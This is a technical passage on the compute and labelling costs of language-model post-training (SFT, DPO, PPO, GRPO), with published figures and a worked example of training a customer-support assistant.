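Reading a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. By this rule, SFT takes 6 operations per parameter for each answer token, and DPO takes 8, or 6 if the reference scores are computed in advance. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) counts 16 for the policy and value network in PPO. A reference model and a reward model of the same size would add 4, and the policy also has to generate the answers. In the paper's PPO runs, a typical step took 582 seconds, including 181 for generation, 160 for updating the policy and 151 for updating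 the value network.

For InstructGPT, reinforcement learning took about 12 times as much computing as SFT, though both were small beside GPT-3's pretraining. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, give more recent figures for Olmo 3. The table shows GPU-hours for the final runs of the 32-billion-parameter models:

| Stage | Instruct | Think |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on direct answers | 647 | None |
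| DPO | 775 | 661 |
| Reinforcement learning, updating the policy | 2,853 | 27,400 |
| Reinforcement learning, generating answers | 2,853 | 68,500 |

The Instruct and Think models share about 1.05 million GPU-hours of pretraining and 18,070 GPU-hours of SFT on reasoning. Reinforcement learning took 7 times as long as DPO for Instruct and 145 times as long for Think, whose answers averaged over 10,000 tokens during training. The GPUs that updated the policy spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for answers. The reinforcement learning used GRPO, with rewards mostly from checking answers, so PPO with a reward model would have needed additional networks.

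Final runs use a small part of the total compute. Across all the Olmo 3 models, the final DPO runs took 1,947 GPU-hours, but experiments brought the DPO total to 67,269. A team should therefore budget for dozens of DPO runs. Reinforcement learning took 1.41 million GPU-hours in all, 21 times as much as DPO. DPO runs are also quicker. Ettinger and colleagues could test a full range of learning rates in about 18 hours, while the final reinforcement-learning runs for the first Think 32B took about five days, including at least one day lost to instability.

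A learned reward model also uses compute that could go to training the policy. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with GRPO under fixed compute budgets. When simple rules scored the answers, the runs with the highest training reward used about 72% of their compute on updates. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, that share was about 44%, partly because scoring used some of the budget. The best split also depended on the test. The runs with the most updating mostly had the highest final-answer accuracy, but a middle setting did best when a judge scored the reasoning steps, so a team should choose its test before tuning the split.

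### Dividing an annotation budget

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, studied how to divide a fixed number of labelled examples between demonstrations for SFT and preference pairs for DPO. Their four tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school maths problems. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples, varying the share of demonstrations from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points.

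Below about 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. As the budget grew, the best results came from giving a larger share of it to preference pairs. On every task except following precise instructions, 5,000 examples did as well when a quarter were demonstrations as 20,000 did when three-quarters were. In maths, the best split was only modestly better than SFT alone.

Running DPO directly on a base model did poorly. Small models barely improved on any task, and larger ones improved in style but only slightly in maths. To see why, the researchers read 50 maths answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The base model often gave only the result, even when its instructions asked for numbered steps. After DPO on 10,000 pairs, it attempted more reasoning but didn't learn the format, and its answers often rambled, averaging 568 characters compared with 457 in the training data. When the same budget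 was split between SFT on 1,000 demonstrations and then DPO on 9,000 pairs, answers averaged 446 characters and far more were correct. Across such benchmarks, using less than 10% of the budget for SFT before DPO improved results by 15% to 20%.

Raghavendra and colleagues propose that this happens because DPO keeps the policy close to its reference model, and a base model seldom reasons in steps. Lowering β, which loosens that constraint, helped slightly. The preference pairs may also have contributed, because a model that had already been through SFT wrote the maths answers, making them off-policy for the base model.

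*How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar pattern with reinforcement learning in place of DPO. It split 20,000 examples of protein function prediction between SFT and reinforcement learning. On test data unlike the training data, the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.97 when SFT used a fifth of the examples, 0.80 when it used none and 0.32 when it used all of them.

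The exact split may not matter much. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on the same four tasks with models of up to 14 billion parameters, using DPO and, in some tests, GRPO. On most tasks, 55% to 75% of the range of possible splits came within 10% of the best score. That standard is loose, because if the best split scores 80, a score of 72 passes, and this 8-point margin is far wider than the average gap between DPO and PPO. Results were noisy below 5,000 examples, so the threshold of 1,000 for using SFT alone is approximate.

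Wang and colleagues recommend a cheap test for larger projects:

1. Train the smallest model in the family at the full data budget, with each of the five splits.
2. Keep the splits that score within 5% or 10% of the best.
3. Use the midpoint of that range for the large model.

In the study's existing runs on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the midpoint came within 5% of the large model's best score in 94% of cases. The training data closely matched the tests, so the method may be less reliable for a general assistant.

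These experiments count examples, but demonstrations and comparisons differ in price. Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per comparison for GPT-4o data, and cite human prices of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison. For most plausible price ratios, preference pairs were still the better purchase after some initial SFT. Training adds little to the cost of human data. At $0.67 each, 10,000 human comparisons cost $6,700, while DPO on them costs about $3 for an 8-billion-parameter model with LoRA, by Wang's estimate.

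In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rises with better pretraining and noisier SFT labels, but falls as the fine-tuning budget grows. A rule about labels is therefore a poor basis for dividing GPU-hours.

### A worked case: a support assistant

Suppose a company building a customer-support assistant has 1,500 written answers, 12,000 comparisons of its model's drafts and no program that can check an answer. Answering the questions above leads to SFT followed by DPO. Demonstrations make up 11% of the data, close to the small share that was enough in Raghavendra's tests, so the team can start without buying more labels. The test sizes and thresholds below are illustrative.

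Before training, the team reserves all the data from a tenth of its customers for testing, which leaves about 1,350 answers and 10,800 comparisons. It collects 300 new customer questions, 100 questions about company policy with known answers, and 100 requests that the assistant must pass to a person. A second employee labels 200 of the comparisons. If the two employees agree on only 60% of them, clearer labelling instructions will probably help more than a different algorithm.

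The team also checks that no prompt appears in both the SFT and DPO data. Raghavendra and colleagues kept the two sets of prompts separate because reuse had hurt performance in early trials. The team should also remove pairs in which both drafts pass the customer to a person, since near-identical refusals caused likelihood displacement in Razin's experiment.

The team trains with SFT for three epochs and saves the model after each. Employees compare each version's answers to the 300 new questions with the starting model's, without knowing which model wrote which. A win rate from 300 comparisons has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so 57% is reasonable evidence of improvement and 52% is not. The team keeps the earliest version that no later version clearly beats. If the model invents refund rules, the team should put the policy text in the prompt, because training on unfamiliar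 facts can make the model invent more. The team should also test handovers to a person at this stage, since Bhatia and colleagues found that SFT usually sets a model's stances.

For DPO, the team uses the SFT model as the reference and sets β to 0.1. It tries several low learning rates and saves four versions within the first epoch. It also runs SFT on the chosen drafts as a control. Employees compare the DPO versions with the SFT model and the control, and the team repeats the policy and handover tests. It stops at the version where the win rate levels off, or earlier if policy errors rise or handovers fall. If DPO doesn't beat the control, these tests show no benefit from the rejected drafts, and the team can keep the simpler model.

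Choosing among many versions on the same 300 questions favours those that scored well by luck, so the team makes its final comparison on questions from the reserved customers. If the chosen model is good enough to release, training ends.

If it isn't, the next thing to try is collecting new comparisons of the DPO model's own drafts. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* recommends generating many drafts per prompt and paying people to label only the most informative pairs, because drafts cost much less than labels. At $0.67 each, 2,000 new labels would cost $1,340, or more if employees who know the products did the labeling.

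**Moving to RLHF.** The team can test whether RLHF is promising before building the system for it. It trains a reward model on all the training comparisons and applies two tests:

- On 500 new pairs of drafts from the DPO model, the reward model should agree with employees nearly as often as they agree with one another, and more often than DPO's implicit reward does.
- For each of the 300 questions, the DPO model writes 16 drafts and the reward model picks one. Employees should clearly prefer that draft to a randomly chosen one, say in 65% of cases.

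Passing both tests would show that the model can write better answers than it usually does, and that the reward model can identify them. If another round of DPO on new pairs fails to achieve most of that improvement, the team has good reason to try RLHF. If the reward model fails on new drafts, the money is better spent on more labels.

Passing both tests doesn't guarantee a better policy, as Ivison's larger reward model showed. The team should therefore start with a short run, and could use online DPO to avoid training a value network. Expanding to full RLHF makes sense only if employees prefer the new answers on customer questions not used in any earlier test, and policy errors and missed handovers don't increase.
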